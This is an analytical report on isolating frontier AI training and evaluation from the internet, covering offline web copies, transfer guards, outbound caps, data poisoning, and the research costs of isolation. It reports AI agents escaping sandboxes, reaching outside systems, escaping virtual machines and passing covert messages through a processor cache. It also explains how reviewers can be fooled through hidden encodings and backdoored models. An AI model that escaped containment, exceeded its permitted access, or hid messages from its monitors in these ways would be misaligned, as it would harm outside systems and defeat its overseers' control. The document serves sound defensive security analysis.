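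All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and most of the questions had short answers. A developer could run a more relevant test by training two copies of an open-weight model, one on the stored web and one on the live web, and comparing them on live tasks. The test can run entirely outside the secured network because the weights are public. It could expose weaknesses in the crawl or the search engine, but it would not reveal problems that affect only stronger models.

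### OpenAI's offline web

In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, OpenAI described how it now trains frontier models without internet access, using a large collection of saved and indexed web content that it called an "offline world". 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI does this for the reinforcement learning of all its frontier models. The models still have browsers, computer-use tools and places to run code, but none of these connect to the live internet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* adds that the company also uses simulated internet environments, so it seems to combine stored pages with at least one of the other substitutes for the live web.

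In a statement on X, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said that the model in the September incident had found a way outside "this offline world". The stored web was therefore already in use on 20 September, before OpenAI announced the change, and the DNS lookups were a gap in its isolation.

Clubic reports that monitoring sent staff a top-priority alert within 12 minutes of the chatbot's first reply, and that a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. But the model continued for almost two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused frontier training for 11 days and resumed it on 1 October, except for the model involved. It also added two separate blocks and says either one would have prevented the connection.

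During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack the new arrangement. In its statement, the company said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, but did find weaknesses in services that still had outside connections. The agents also escaped from virtual machines and passed messages between isolated tasks through a shared processor cache. One agent changed how quickly the processor could load certain data, and another measured the delay. ynet notes that in most of the communication tests, researchers had suggested possible channels or supplied a method, so these results don't show that a model in training would find the same channel unaided.

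OpenAI's policy leaves room for some tests on real sites. According to Engadget, the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". Customers' agents can still browse. OpenAI intends to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said which safeguards would be enough. On 18 November, it restated the policy and said that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. A model trained this way may therefore first use the live web in a late evaluation or after deployment, and staff will need to look for mistakes then that did not appear when it used stored pages.

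UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that it remains unknown how well the stored web works compared with the open one. OpenAI acknowledged in a post quoted by IANS's *Rogue AI threat* that a live connection is useful for teaching web skills, but said it also gives a misaligned agent opportunities to affect outside systems.

### Anthropic's restriction on evaluations

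Anthropic had announced a restriction of its own on 9 October, and reports differ on what it covers. The New Indian Express refers to the company's "newest models", which could include models in training. The Tribune, Clubic and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) all describe a restriction on internal evaluations. Anthropic's report concerns evaluations and internal use, so the restriction more likely covers only internal evaluations.

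The Tribune says that Anthropic has moved some public evaluations offline and discontinued others, and will keep the restriction until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. For training, the Tribune mentions repairs to environments, a review of past records, and broader alignment training that covers web search and computer use, but no cut in internet access. None of this shows that Anthropic trains its models without the live web.

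Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes four incidents during evaluations earlier in the year. In three, its models reached real systems because of a mistake in an outside company's test environment. In the fourth, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. Better network settings might have prevented the first three incidents, but not the fourth.

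### Why an offline agent is not an outbound cap

Cutting off an agent's access to the live web restricts what the agent can reach. A cluster can do this independently of an outbound cap, which limits how much data anyone can remove, including an intruder who never touches the agent.

A cap would not have stopped the September incident. At 150 bytes per lookup, a cap of 10 GB a day allows over 60 million lookups, and the model needed only enough to ask a chatbot some questions. A cap can't distinguish those lookups from legitimate traffic, and they would not noticeably delay anything else.

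An intruder who has stolen a researcher's password doesn't need the agent's browser. ynet reports that OpenAI cannot disconnect its infrastructure completely because running and supervising experiments requires outside connections. According to Clubic, its researchers still control experiments remotely. Stolen weights could leave through any of these connections, and the time needed to move 144 GB would depend on the connection's speed and any limit on it. Replacing live pages with stored ones would not remove these connections or slow a transfer over them.

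OpenAI's November post refers to perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet, which sounds stricter than the October account. The company may have removed the remaining connections since October, or may have meant only that models can't use them. If staff can still reach the cluster from outside, OpenAI needs to limit how much data can leave through their connections to protect against theft, however well it has isolated its agents.

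## Checking what crosses the boundary in each direction

An isolated developer still sends some files out, such as answers for raters, and brings others in, such as labels and training tasks. An outbound cap limits the size of outgoing files but not their contents, and it has no effect on incoming files, so the developer needs some way to check files going in both directions.

### What makes a transfer reviewable

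The SL5 draft and government rules for secret networks suggest that a reviewable transfer has a fixed format, a declared purpose, a size quota, a log entry and a named person who can refuse it.

With a fixed format, software can do most of the checking. According to GCSB's *Data Import and Export* (2025), highly formatted text is less likely to contain hidden data, and gateways on classified networks must check the type and range of each value that leaves. The reviewer can compare the contents with the declared purpose. Training logs, for example, don't belong in a batch of medical answers for raters. The quota stops someone from using an approved purpose as cover for a much larger transfer.

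The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) recommends logging who authorised each transfer, what moved, where, when, why and how. On secret networks, a trustworthy source must review and digitally sign every export, and staff must verify the full log at least once a month. The signature exposes any later change to the file. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve critical operations on protected models, and the same rule would be sensible for batches of outputs. Neither approver should need the batch to finish a training run, because that would give them a reason to approve it despite doubts.

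Trusted research environments, where researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records, have a similar problem when results leave. *Egress Patterns* lists four methods they use: automatic approval without any check, a person reading the results, a person using a risk tool, and software deciding alone. Software alone could check a file of labels, but a batch of model outputs needs a person as well.

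### An outgoing batch of model outputs

Suppose the developer is sending a vendor the weekly batch of 100,000 comparisons. The guard, a dedicated computer on the secured network, reads the proposed batch and writes a new file to the encrypted disk, so the copy omits any hidden metadata in the original.

| Field | What the guard accepts | Where data could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Batch number | The next number in the series | Nowhere |
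| Purpose | One entry from a short approved list | A few bits in the choice of entry |
| Prompt number | Each number on the approved list, once | The order of the items |
| Outputs A and B | Plain text, up to 8,000 characters each | The order of the two outputs, and their wording |
| Signatures | Valid signatures from two authorised people | Almost nowhere |

The order of the items can hide a surprising amount. There are 100,000! (100,000 factorial) ways to arrange them, so whoever picks the order can encode

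log2(100,000!) ≈ 1.5 million bits ≈ 190 KB

That is enough for almost 6,000 encryption keys. Choosing which output comes first in each pair adds another 12.5 KB. The guard can close both channels by using its own random numbers to shuffle the items and the order of outputs within each pair. A record of the new order stays inside so that the developer can match the returning labels to the outputs.

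The guard can also remove invisible characters and repeated spaces, search for project names, and reject a batch that exceeds its quota. But it can't change the wording, because the raters have to judge it.

Harmless answers can also become sensitive in bulk. GCSB warns that a collection of text may deserve a higher classification than the individual pieces. A rival who saw 5,000 answers about chip design would learn how good the unreleased model is at the subject, but would learn little from just one.

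On a live link, such as the one across the inner boundary, a sender can also hide data in message headers or in the time between messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) addresses this in a different setting, where an outside verifier wants to know what computing a cluster's owner has done. The verifier taps the cables and keeps hashes (short fingerprints) of the data to check later. Those checks cannot remove the hidden channels, so the design adds a gateway device that erases them. A developer could use a similar device next to its outbound cap.

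### The labels that come back

The vendor returns a file with one line per comparison. A second guard checks four fields.

| Field | What the guard accepts | What a dishonest vendor could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Batch number | A batch still waiting for labels | Nothing |
| Item number | Every number from 1 to 100,000, once and in order | Nothing |
| Rater number | A number from the list for that batch | Credit one rater's work to another |
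| Choice | A, B, or a dash for no answer | Send false labels |

This guard also writes a new file from the values it has read. GCSB recommends this kind of conversion for incoming data because it can destroy most malicious active content.

The choice is easy to check because it fits in one byte, so a tester can try all 256 possible values and confirm that the guard accepts only three. An 8,000-character text field has around 10^15,800 possible values, even if the guard permits only the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Letting raters add a 200-character comment would lose most of this advantage, because the vendor could then send 20 MB of free text with every batch.

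A simple format also protects the guard. The NCSC assumes that attackers in this setting can develop or obtain exploits for unknown flaws and chain several together. A program that reads four short fields gives attackers less to exploit than one that interprets documents and images.

### Environments are code

Training environments are much harder to admit. GCSB requires classified networks to block all executables and active content from entering, but an environment consists largely of programs, so a developer who followed that rule strictly could not import one.

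A workable compromise is to control where the code can run. The guard checks each delivery against a list of every file's name, type, size and hash, and rejects any file that isn't listed or whose hash doesn't match. The code then runs only on confined machines in the secured network, never in the weight enclave.

The hash shows that nobody changed the delivery after it was approved, but not that the approved version was safe. If the vendor supplies source code, the developer can rebuild the programs inside the cluster instead of trusting the vendor's compiled ones, though reviewers may still miss malicious lines in the source. The environment's text also eventually reaches the model, and a test log can contain a prompt injection that neither a length limit nor a hash will catch.

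### RAND's design for inference

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies strict interfaces to a whole facility that only runs finished models. The design aims to meet SL5. It divides the system into strictly separate partitions, uses data diodes, and relies on formally verified protocols for communication between zones.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets its specification for every possible input. It would suit the label guard because the specification is short: accept these four fields with these values, and reject everything else. A proof would show that no other input could get through, including inputs that no tester thought of, but not that the raters had answered honestly. Formal verification is a poor fit for output text, because nobody knows how to specify "contains no hidden message" in a way that a program can check.

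RAND says developers could build such a center today with proven technologies, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It considers the design less suitable for general use because of its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. These constraints are tolerable for inference, where a prompt goes in, an answer comes out, and the format can stay the same for years.

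The assumption of fixed software fails most clearly for research. Researchers constantly change the training code, the harness and the graders, and each change could invalidate an earlier proof. The weights change too. Limited connectivity is also a problem, because an agent in training needs a reply within seconds and researchers need to investigate failing runs while they are still going.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, made similar choices for an AI data center that has to withstand attacks by a nation-state. Their facility tolerates delays, runs fixed software without networking, accepts only restricted physical inputs and has few people on site. They started from the losses the owner wants to avoid, then cut every unnecessary step and feature. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". This is a serious objection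 to any secure research cluster, which has to stay fairly general to be useful.

Even so, a research developer can use part of the approach. Batches of labels can arrive late, and disks are restricted physical inputs. The guards and their message formats don't have to change every day, even if the training software does. The developer could therefore build the guards as fixed, purpose-made devices and accept that each new field will need another proof.

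This would still take new work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the field's ten most important priorities, with help from more than 20 experts. Formal verification of security properties, such as a guarantee against unauthorised transfers, came ninth.

### How long it takes to read everything

The outputs still need a reader. In the reference case, 2 million outputs of about 750 words each leave for human feedback. At 240 words a minute, reading them all takes

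2,000,000 × 750 / 240 ≈ 6.25 million minutes ≈ 104,000 hours

That is 52 person-years of 2,000 hours each, or about $6 million at $60 an hour, for a single reading with no time to look anything up. The commands from 10 million agent training trajectories come to about 7.5 billion words, which would take 260 person-years to read at the same speed, and people read code more slowly than prose.

A model inside the boundary could read all 2 million outputs for around $10,000, even at RAND's upper estimate of what older models cost to run. It could flag project names, passwords or discussions of training methods for a person to examine. But a model reviewer can miss things too, and the developer should not rely on the protected model to review its own outputs.

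### Sampling and its limits

A random sample takes much less time. If a fraction p of the items is bad and reviewers read n of them, the chance that at least one bad item is in the sample is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.1% of outputs have a problem, a random sample of 3,000, as in the audit of an AI judge, has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Checking 3,000 outputs at just over three minutes each takes one person about a month. Random samples are less useful when a single item can do serious damage. If one output in a weekly batch of 200,000 contains a password, a sample of 3,000 has only a 1.5% chance of including it, so software has to search every output for such secrets.

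Reviewers also have to recognise a bad item when they see it. If they do so with probability r, the chance of catching at least one becomes

1 − (1 − r × p)^n

With the same sample, the chance falls to 78% if r is 50%, and to 26% if r is 10%. For a well-made hidden encoding, r is close to zero, and a larger sample doesn't help. If an intruder hides data in the choice between synonyms, for example, every sentence reads normally, and a reviewer could read the entire batch without noticing anything.

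The outbound cap slows theft even if no one recognises the encoding. With a quota of 800 MB per weekly batch, a thief would need 180 weeks to remove a 144 GB copy of the weights, even if the batches contained nothing else. Recomputing the outputs on a second server would make the theft slower still. Human review mainly helps catch other problems, such as a wrong file in the batch or an answer that openly describes unreleased research.

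### Screening what comes in

In the SL5 draft's staging area, software checks for poisoning, jailbreaks and other adversarial content in everything a model might read, including code, configuration files and images. Data that passes can move on, while the rest stays in quarantine until people decide what to do with it. Thiergart and colleagues want stricter thresholds for riskier material, such as training data and the code that runs the infrastructure.

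The draft is inconsistent about how much data people must review. Its overview says that data stays in staging until it has been through both automated detection and human review. The detailed rules require human review only for quarantined data, which is data the software flagged, found ambiguous or failed to process. They also allow people to review only a sample of the quarantined data, provided it is large enough to test the detector.

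Under the narrower rule, people never see an attack that fools the software. Suppose an attacker plants 250 poisoned documents in a delivery of 1 million, and the detector catches 90% of them, letting 25 through. The developer could also have people read a random sample of the documents that passed, but a sample of 3,000 would have only a 7% chance of including a poisoned one. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would send about 10,000 clean documents to quarantine. At 750 words each, those would take over 500 hours to read.

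Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that robust detection remains unsolved. They also point out that malicious code may target the language models that review it, so adding an AI reviewer gives attackers another target. If detection fails, the outbound cap still limits theft of the weights, but it doesn't stop a poisoned model from sabotaging research inside the network.

### How little poisoned data is enough

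Experiments suggest that an attacker may need to poison very few documents. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute pre-trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The attack was unreliable with only 100. Subtler behaviours than gibberish may take more examples. But if the number needed stays roughly constant, the poisoned fraction shrinks as the data set grows, and random sampling becomes less likely to find any of it.

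In the first experiments on human feedback, attackers had to poison a larger share of the data. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr simulated a malicious rater who added a secret trigger to prompts and marked the more harmful answer as better. When they poisoned 0.5% of the comparisons, the reward model's accuracy at identifying the harmful answer fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. They had to poison about 5% to pass the backdoor on to the language model. In 2024, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning 0.5% could be enough with direct preference optimization if the attacker picked the most influential examples.

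Whether one rater could supply these percentages of the data depends on how the developer divides up the work. Among 50,000 occasional raters, the average person supplies 0.002% of the labels. In an in-house team of 111, the average is about 0.9%. In Anthropic's 2022 project, roughly 20 people supplied 80% of the data, an average of 4% each, which is close to what Rando and Tramèr's attack required. A small, vetted team reduces the chance of hiring a malicious rater but gives each rater more influence. The developer can limit that influence by capping how many labels it accepts from any one person.

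The label guard makes the trigger attack harder. If the developer chooses the prompts and the rater can return only A or B, the rater cannot insert a secret phrase. They can still use something already in the text, for example by always preferring answers that recommend a particular company's drug. Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that flipping selected labels, without changing any text, could make a model write longer answers.

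### What defences have achieved

Asking three people about each pair and taking the majority vote gives limited protection against malicious raters, because honest raters often disagree. Suppose an attacker controls 1% of the raters, and two honest raters agree 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's did. About 3% of the pairs go to one malicious rater and two honest ones, and the malicious rater decides the 27% of these on which the honest two split. The attacker's share of all decisions falls only from 1% to about 0.8%, while the developer pays for three times as many labels. On clearer questions, where honest raters agree 95% of the time, it falls to about 0.2%. Majority votes are therefore most useful for clear questions, such as whether an answer is dangerous.

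Filtering the training data has had mixed results. In 2023, Wan and colleagues attacked models during instruction tuning with only about 100 poisoned examples. Removing suspicious examples gave moderate protection but made the models less accurate. Some poisoned data may contain nothing a filter could detect. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also began to favour owls, though the numbers had no visible connection to owls. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model, so it matters most for developers who train on text generated by earlier versions of their own models.

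Further training can remove a backdoor if the developer knows the trigger. In the 2025 pre-training study, around 2,000 examples of the model ignoring the trigger almost eliminated the backdoored behaviour. Removal is harder when the developer doesn't know the trigger. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The behaviour survived ordinary safety training, and training on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes taught the models to hide it better.

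A follow-up by Anthropic had more success with a simple classifier that read the models' internal activations. It detected when the models were about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. The classifier needs direct access to the model, so it would have to run in the weight enclave, where it could check every response without sending any out. However, the researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and one planted by a foreign intelligence service might be harder to detect.

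## What isolation costs in research speed

Guards, reviews and quarantine all take time, and copying outside services takes work. An isolated developer can lose speed in four ways.

| Cost | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delay within a training run | A guard checks every tool call | The run takes longer |
| Delay between experiments | A researcher waits for a new library to pass screening | The team tests fewer ideas |
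| Labour | Engineers rebuild a booking site and keep it current | Staff have less time for research |
| Lower model quality | An agent first meets the live web after training | Each model is somewhat weaker |

A loss of quality sets the developer back by a fixed amount, while slower experiments reduce the rate of progress. Suppose a model's score on a browsing test normally improves by 2 points a month, and offline training lowers the score by 3 points. The developer then stays a month and a half behind. If waiting instead cuts the number of useful experiments by a fifth, the developer falls further behind every month.

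### Eleven-day rounds and one-minute approvals

Human feedback shows what a delay of days does. Suppose a developer normally needs seven days to generate outputs, have a vendor rate them and train on the labels. Two days of review before the outputs leave and two more before the labels enter make this an eleven-day round. In a 90-day quarter, that leaves time for

90 / 11 ≈ 8 rounds, instead of 90 / 7 ≈ 13

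At the slower pace, the 14 weekly batches behind Llama 2 would have taken 22 weeks.

Reading all 100,000 comparisons in two days would take more than 600 people working eight-hour days. Ten people can read a random sample of 3,000 outputs in that time, while software searches the rest.

The developer can recover most of the lost rounds by overlapping them. If a new batch starts every seven days, while the previous one is still in review, 12 batches finish in the quarter. But the model writing each batch has not yet been trained on the batch before it, so the labels are slightly more out of date when they arrive.

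In agent training, the number of exchanges matters much more. If an attempt normally takes time T and makes n tool calls, a delay of d on each call stretches it to

T + n × d

If an agent makes 100 tool calls in a 30-minute attempt, a guard that adds 0.1 seconds per call lengthens the attempt by 10 seconds, or about 0.6%. A person who takes one minute to approve each call adds 100 minutes, which makes the attempt more than four times as long.

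The guard adds only 0.1 seconds to each call if it can keep up. With 32,000 attempts running at once, the size of one large DeepSeek job, about 1,800 calls arrive every second, so the guard has to process around 180 at once, and more during bursts. If it has less capacity than that, a queue forms and the delay keeps growing.

Even at 20 calls per attempt, the reference case would also need 200 million human approvals, which would take about 1,700 person-years and cost $200 million at $60 an hour.

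| Exchange | Usual wait | Can a person review it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of outputs for raters | About a week | Yes, by reading a sample |
| Batch of returning labels | About a week | Yes, though software can do most of it |
| New tasks, packages or web pages | Weeks | Yes, by sampling and checking what software flags |
| Live conversation with a rater | Seconds per reply | No |
| Tool call and observation | Seconds | No |

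People can still supervise agent training without approving each call. They can approve the environment and the list of tools before a run, read a sample of attempts afterwards, and stop the run if a monitor finds something alarming.

### Training while other attempts are still running

How much a short delay slows research also depends on how the developer organises the run. In synchronous reinforcement learning, the inference servers generate a batch of attempts and wait for the slowest one to finish. The trainer then updates the weights, and the servers start the next batch with the new version. If most attempts take ten minutes and a few take an hour, much of the hardware is idle for 50 minutes.

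Asynchronous reinforcement learning overlaps generation and training. The servers start a new attempt whenever an old one ends, and the trainer makes an update as soon as it has enough finished attempts, so some of the data is stale. Researchers measure the staleness as a lag, the number of updates the trainer has made since the version that produced the attempt. Roughly,

lag = time from the start of an attempt to its use in training / time between updates

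If the trainer updates the model every five minutes, a 30-minute attempt is six updates out of date when it finishes. Some systems reduce this lag by loading new weights into the servers during an attempt.

The usual correction weights each token by how much its probability has changed since the older version wrote it, similar to the reweighting of old comparisons in human feedback. Standard methods also limit how far the model can move from the version that produced the data. When the lag is long, this limit keeps the model close to an outdated version of itself.

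AReaL, a system that researchers from Ant Group and Tsinghua University published in 2025, measures the limit from a recent version instead. It also caps the lag by delaying new attempts when the trainer falls behind. On maths and programming tasks, it trained up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems with the same number of GPUs, and its final scores were as good or better.

AReaL also compares different caps on lag in training a model of 1.5 billion parameters. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model scored about 42% with no lag, 41% with a lag of up to eight updates, and 37% with no cap on lag. With the standard limit instead of the new one, a lag of up to eight updates reduced the score to about 36%.

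Other studies had similar results. In *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions about 40% faster than a synchronous run, with the same final performance. They also found that larger models were less affected by stale data. PipelineRL (2025), which loads new weights while attempts are still in progress, learned about twice as fast as conventional methods. Prime Intellect used servers scattered across the internet for INTELLECT-2 (2025) and found that a lag of up to four updates did no measurable harm.

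*Prosperity before Collapse* (2025) reports a much higher tolerance. Its method restrains only the tokens whose probabilities have changed the most. Using data at least 256 updates old, it matched ordinary training on models of up to 32 billion parameters. These lags are not directly comparable, because one project's update may change the model far more than another's. The tests also relied heavily on maths problems, where an attempt is usually a single long answer, so they are weaker evidence about agents that make a hundred tool calls.

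For the 30-minute attempt above, the guard's extra 10 seconds would increase the lag only from 6 updates to 6.03. A developer who wants a lag of at most eight updates could allow another ten minutes, or 6 seconds per call. An automatic guard should need much less than that.

Human approval would raise the lag to 26 updates, well above AReaL's eight but far below 256. With the right training method, staleness alone might not rule out human approval, but the staffing required still would.

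A developer that trains asynchronously can also finish as many attempts per hour as before by keeping more of them open at once. If attempts last 130 minutes instead of 30, it needs 4.3 times as many sandboxes. At Amazon's costs, this would raise the sandbox bill from 1.7–4.0% of the cost of the GPUs to 7–17%. The inference servers would also have to store their intermediate calculations for every waiting attempt or redo them later. With the automatic guard, the developer needs only 0.6% more open attempts.

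### Waiting for software, and keeping the copies current

Researchers feel isolation most between runs. On a connected network, someone who needs a new library can install it in minutes. On an air-gapped one, the library has to go through the staging area unless the local mirror already has it. If an experiment takes r days, and a share q of experiments needs an outside item that takes w days to arrive, the average experiment takes

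r + q × w

If experiments take two days each and a third of them need something new that requires a three-day wait, a researcher who works on one experiment at a time completes 30 per quarter instead of 45. A better-stocked mirror that reduces that share to 5% would raise the number to about 42. Researchers can do other work while they wait, so the real loss is smaller, but debugging often has to proceed one step at a time.

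Six full-time reviewers could handle the requests if 2,000 researchers each asked for one new item a month and each request took half an hour to check. But a requested item often depends on dozens of other packages, and half an hour is not enough to read their code.

Environments change more often. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer objected in a post on X to the idea that developers could simply put their models in a sandbox, according to UNN, which cites TechCrunch. The engineer said that training runs need many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test environments.

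Under the SL5 draft, most of this work can stay fast. Researchers work inside the secured network, so they can edit an environment and run it on a confined machine without sending anything across the outer boundary. Delays occur when they need something from outside, or when they change code that runs in the weight enclave, which must be tested and signed. They can reduce the signing delay by debugging the training code on a less capable model outside the enclave and submitting only the version that works. However, some faults appear only at full scale, and each repair would then have to go through signing while the large run waits.

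Copies also need upkeep. The extra labour is mainly screening each delivery and repairing whatever fails offline, since a connected developer also has to build and test coding tasks. If 9,000 new tasks arrive every quarter, 5% of them fail, and each repair takes two hours, the repairs take 900 hours. At $60 an hour, that is $54,000, which is small compared with the $1.47 million that OpenSWE's tasks cost to build and select.

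Working copies of websites take more labor because each one is a separate piece of software. If one engineer needs a month to build a site and a week per quarter to update it, 100 sites take more than eight person-years to build and about as much every year to maintain. A developer could have coding agents do much of this, but someone still has to check that the scoring rules accept only correct work.

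### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the clearest public example of a developer isolating agents already in training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI restored a limited, secure way to run code fairly quickly, then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

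OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of training and evaluation jobs for its Astra model were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it restarted the large run on 28 August.

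The pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI said in its newsletter that it had not paused all research, training or customer products.

Isolation was only one reason for the delay. OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might be capable of serious cyberattacks and wanted more evidence of the model's alignment before starting the largest run. It used the pause to harden its networks and extend its monitoring.

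OpenAI's September pause, which ended on 1 October after 11 days, covered training with tools on its most capable models, according to The Business Times' *Another OpenAI sandbox failure lets AI agent reach internet, prompting training pause* (2026). OpenAI also abandoned the model that had reached an outside chatbot, so it lost at least part of the computing power already used on that model. The run should have stopped automatically after the alert but did not.

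Together, the two pauses lasted 25 days, or 27% of the 92 days from July to September. That percentage doesn't measure how much isolation slowed OpenAI's research. The pauses covered different work, and researchers could run smaller experiments or write code during them, but some jobs were on hold for longer than the official pause.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience on a smaller scale. In August, it reported that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Several of its teams then worked on tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and new evaluation designs, with help from the NCSC. By 1 October, the institute could resume most evaluation work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It described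 this work as only the first phase.

Much of this came from retrofitting systems that people were already using. OpenAI had to find out what each job needed, move it, and test it again while expensive hardware sat idle. A developer who designs for isolation from the start still has to do the engineering, but can do it before the training run depends on it.

Isolation can also cause pauses after the retrofit, as it did in September, when OpenAI stopped training because the isolation around its stored web had failed. A developer that stops for 11 days once a year to repair such a failure loses 3% of the year, and one that stops three times loses 9%. An outbound cap or an air gap might make these failures less dangerous and perhaps shorten the pauses, but the developer would still need to find out what went wrong.

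### The running cost of monitoring and testing

Some of OpenAI's new overhead continues even when nothing goes wrong. Monitoring is the largest part with a published figure. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI put the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, and said the figure varies substantially between workloads.

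eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as devoting a fifth of a computing cluster to policing other models. That overstates it, because updating the weights is not inference and many other jobs do not need this monitoring. In the *Beam* system, a little over four-fifths of the GPUs ran the model. If the developer monitored all the inference at OpenAI's rate, it would need another 1,715 GPUs, or 16% more for the whole job. If it had to find them within the same cluster, the job would run about 14% slower.

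That is still over twenty times the 0.6% that the automatic guard adds to an attempt. But the monitoring isn't a result of cutting the network connection, since OpenAI also monitors agents that can reach outside systems. It has concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. A developer with an air gap would probably want similar monitoring, and would have to run the classifiers in the weight enclave because they read the model's internal activity.

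False alarms can also slow research. If OpenAI's monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false positive, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. If one unresolved alarm a week stopped a run for four hours, the run would lose 2.4% of its time, even if every alarm turned out to be harmless.

OpenAI has not quantified its other running costs. It has reserved "substantial compute" for agents that continuously attack its own training environment, according to its statement in ETV Bharat. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements slow the release of models. Those requirements include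 alignment evidence and safety reviews as well as isolation, so reconnecting the training environment to the internet would not eliminate the slowdown.

### Is it worth the cost?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that separating data centers from the internet would add huge overhead. According to UNN's report of his remarks, he said research teams would more or less have to move into data centers in places such as Iowa. He was not convinced that the security benefit would justify this burden for a company that did it alone.

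This objection is strong against a data center that nobody can access remotely, but weaker against the SL5 draft, whose secured network can extend over encrypted links to hardened offices in cities. Researchers would have to leave their phones outside and give up working from home, but they would not have to move near the data center. The developer would have more buildings to secure, and each office would give an attacker another way in.

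The security engineer's objection is about the volume of change, and it is harder to answer by adding offices. However, the engineer called sandboxing a tractable problem, though more complicated than it sounds, according to the Lowyat.NET report *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

Some security specialists wanted strict isolation as soon as the Hugging Face attack became public. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reported that experts thought ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for models with the strongest cyber skills, because OpenAI's agents had got past them. These experts were discussing evaluations, which should be easier to air-gap than training because they involve fewer people and change less often.

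OpenAI has since moved much closer to their position. It now trains its frontier models offline and, Engadget reports, considers live access unnecessary for training. OpenAI competes on how well its agents use the web, so it had a strong commercial reason to keep the connection if removing it did serious harm. But it announced the policy only weeks after resuming training, before it could have seen much of the long-term effect.

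OpenAI cut off its models, while Adler was considering the overhead of cutting off whole data centers, including from the researchers who work on them remotely, so OpenAI's decision does not refute Adler. A developer who copied OpenAI's policy would avoid most of that overhead, but thieves could still exploit the staff connections.

For agents, offline training has some advantages that offset its drawbacks. Stored pages stay the same from one run to the next, so a researcher who changes the training method can be more confident that the new method caused any change in the score. On the live web, the researcher could need several repeat runs to rule out a changed page or a new search ranking, and those runs would add far more delay than a guard does.

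A local search index also avoids query fees and rate limits. For quick tests of training methods, like those Alibaba's team ran on its copy of Wikipedia, working offline may be faster.

The loss of model quality could still outweigh these savings. *DeepResearcher* reports an advantage of up to 7.2 points over agents trained on a local corpus, which suggests that it might, although the systems also differed in other ways. At the assumed improvement of 2 points a month, losing 7.2 points would set a developer back by more than three and a half months, and losing 1 point would set it back by two weeks.

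Adler's doubt about acting alone would remain even if isolation slowed research only slightly. A company that isolates its training protects other people's websites as well as its own weights, but only that company falls behind its rivals. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to The Business Times. If the leading developers all accepted similar delays, isolation would put none of them at much of a disadvantage, though it would still slow research at each company.
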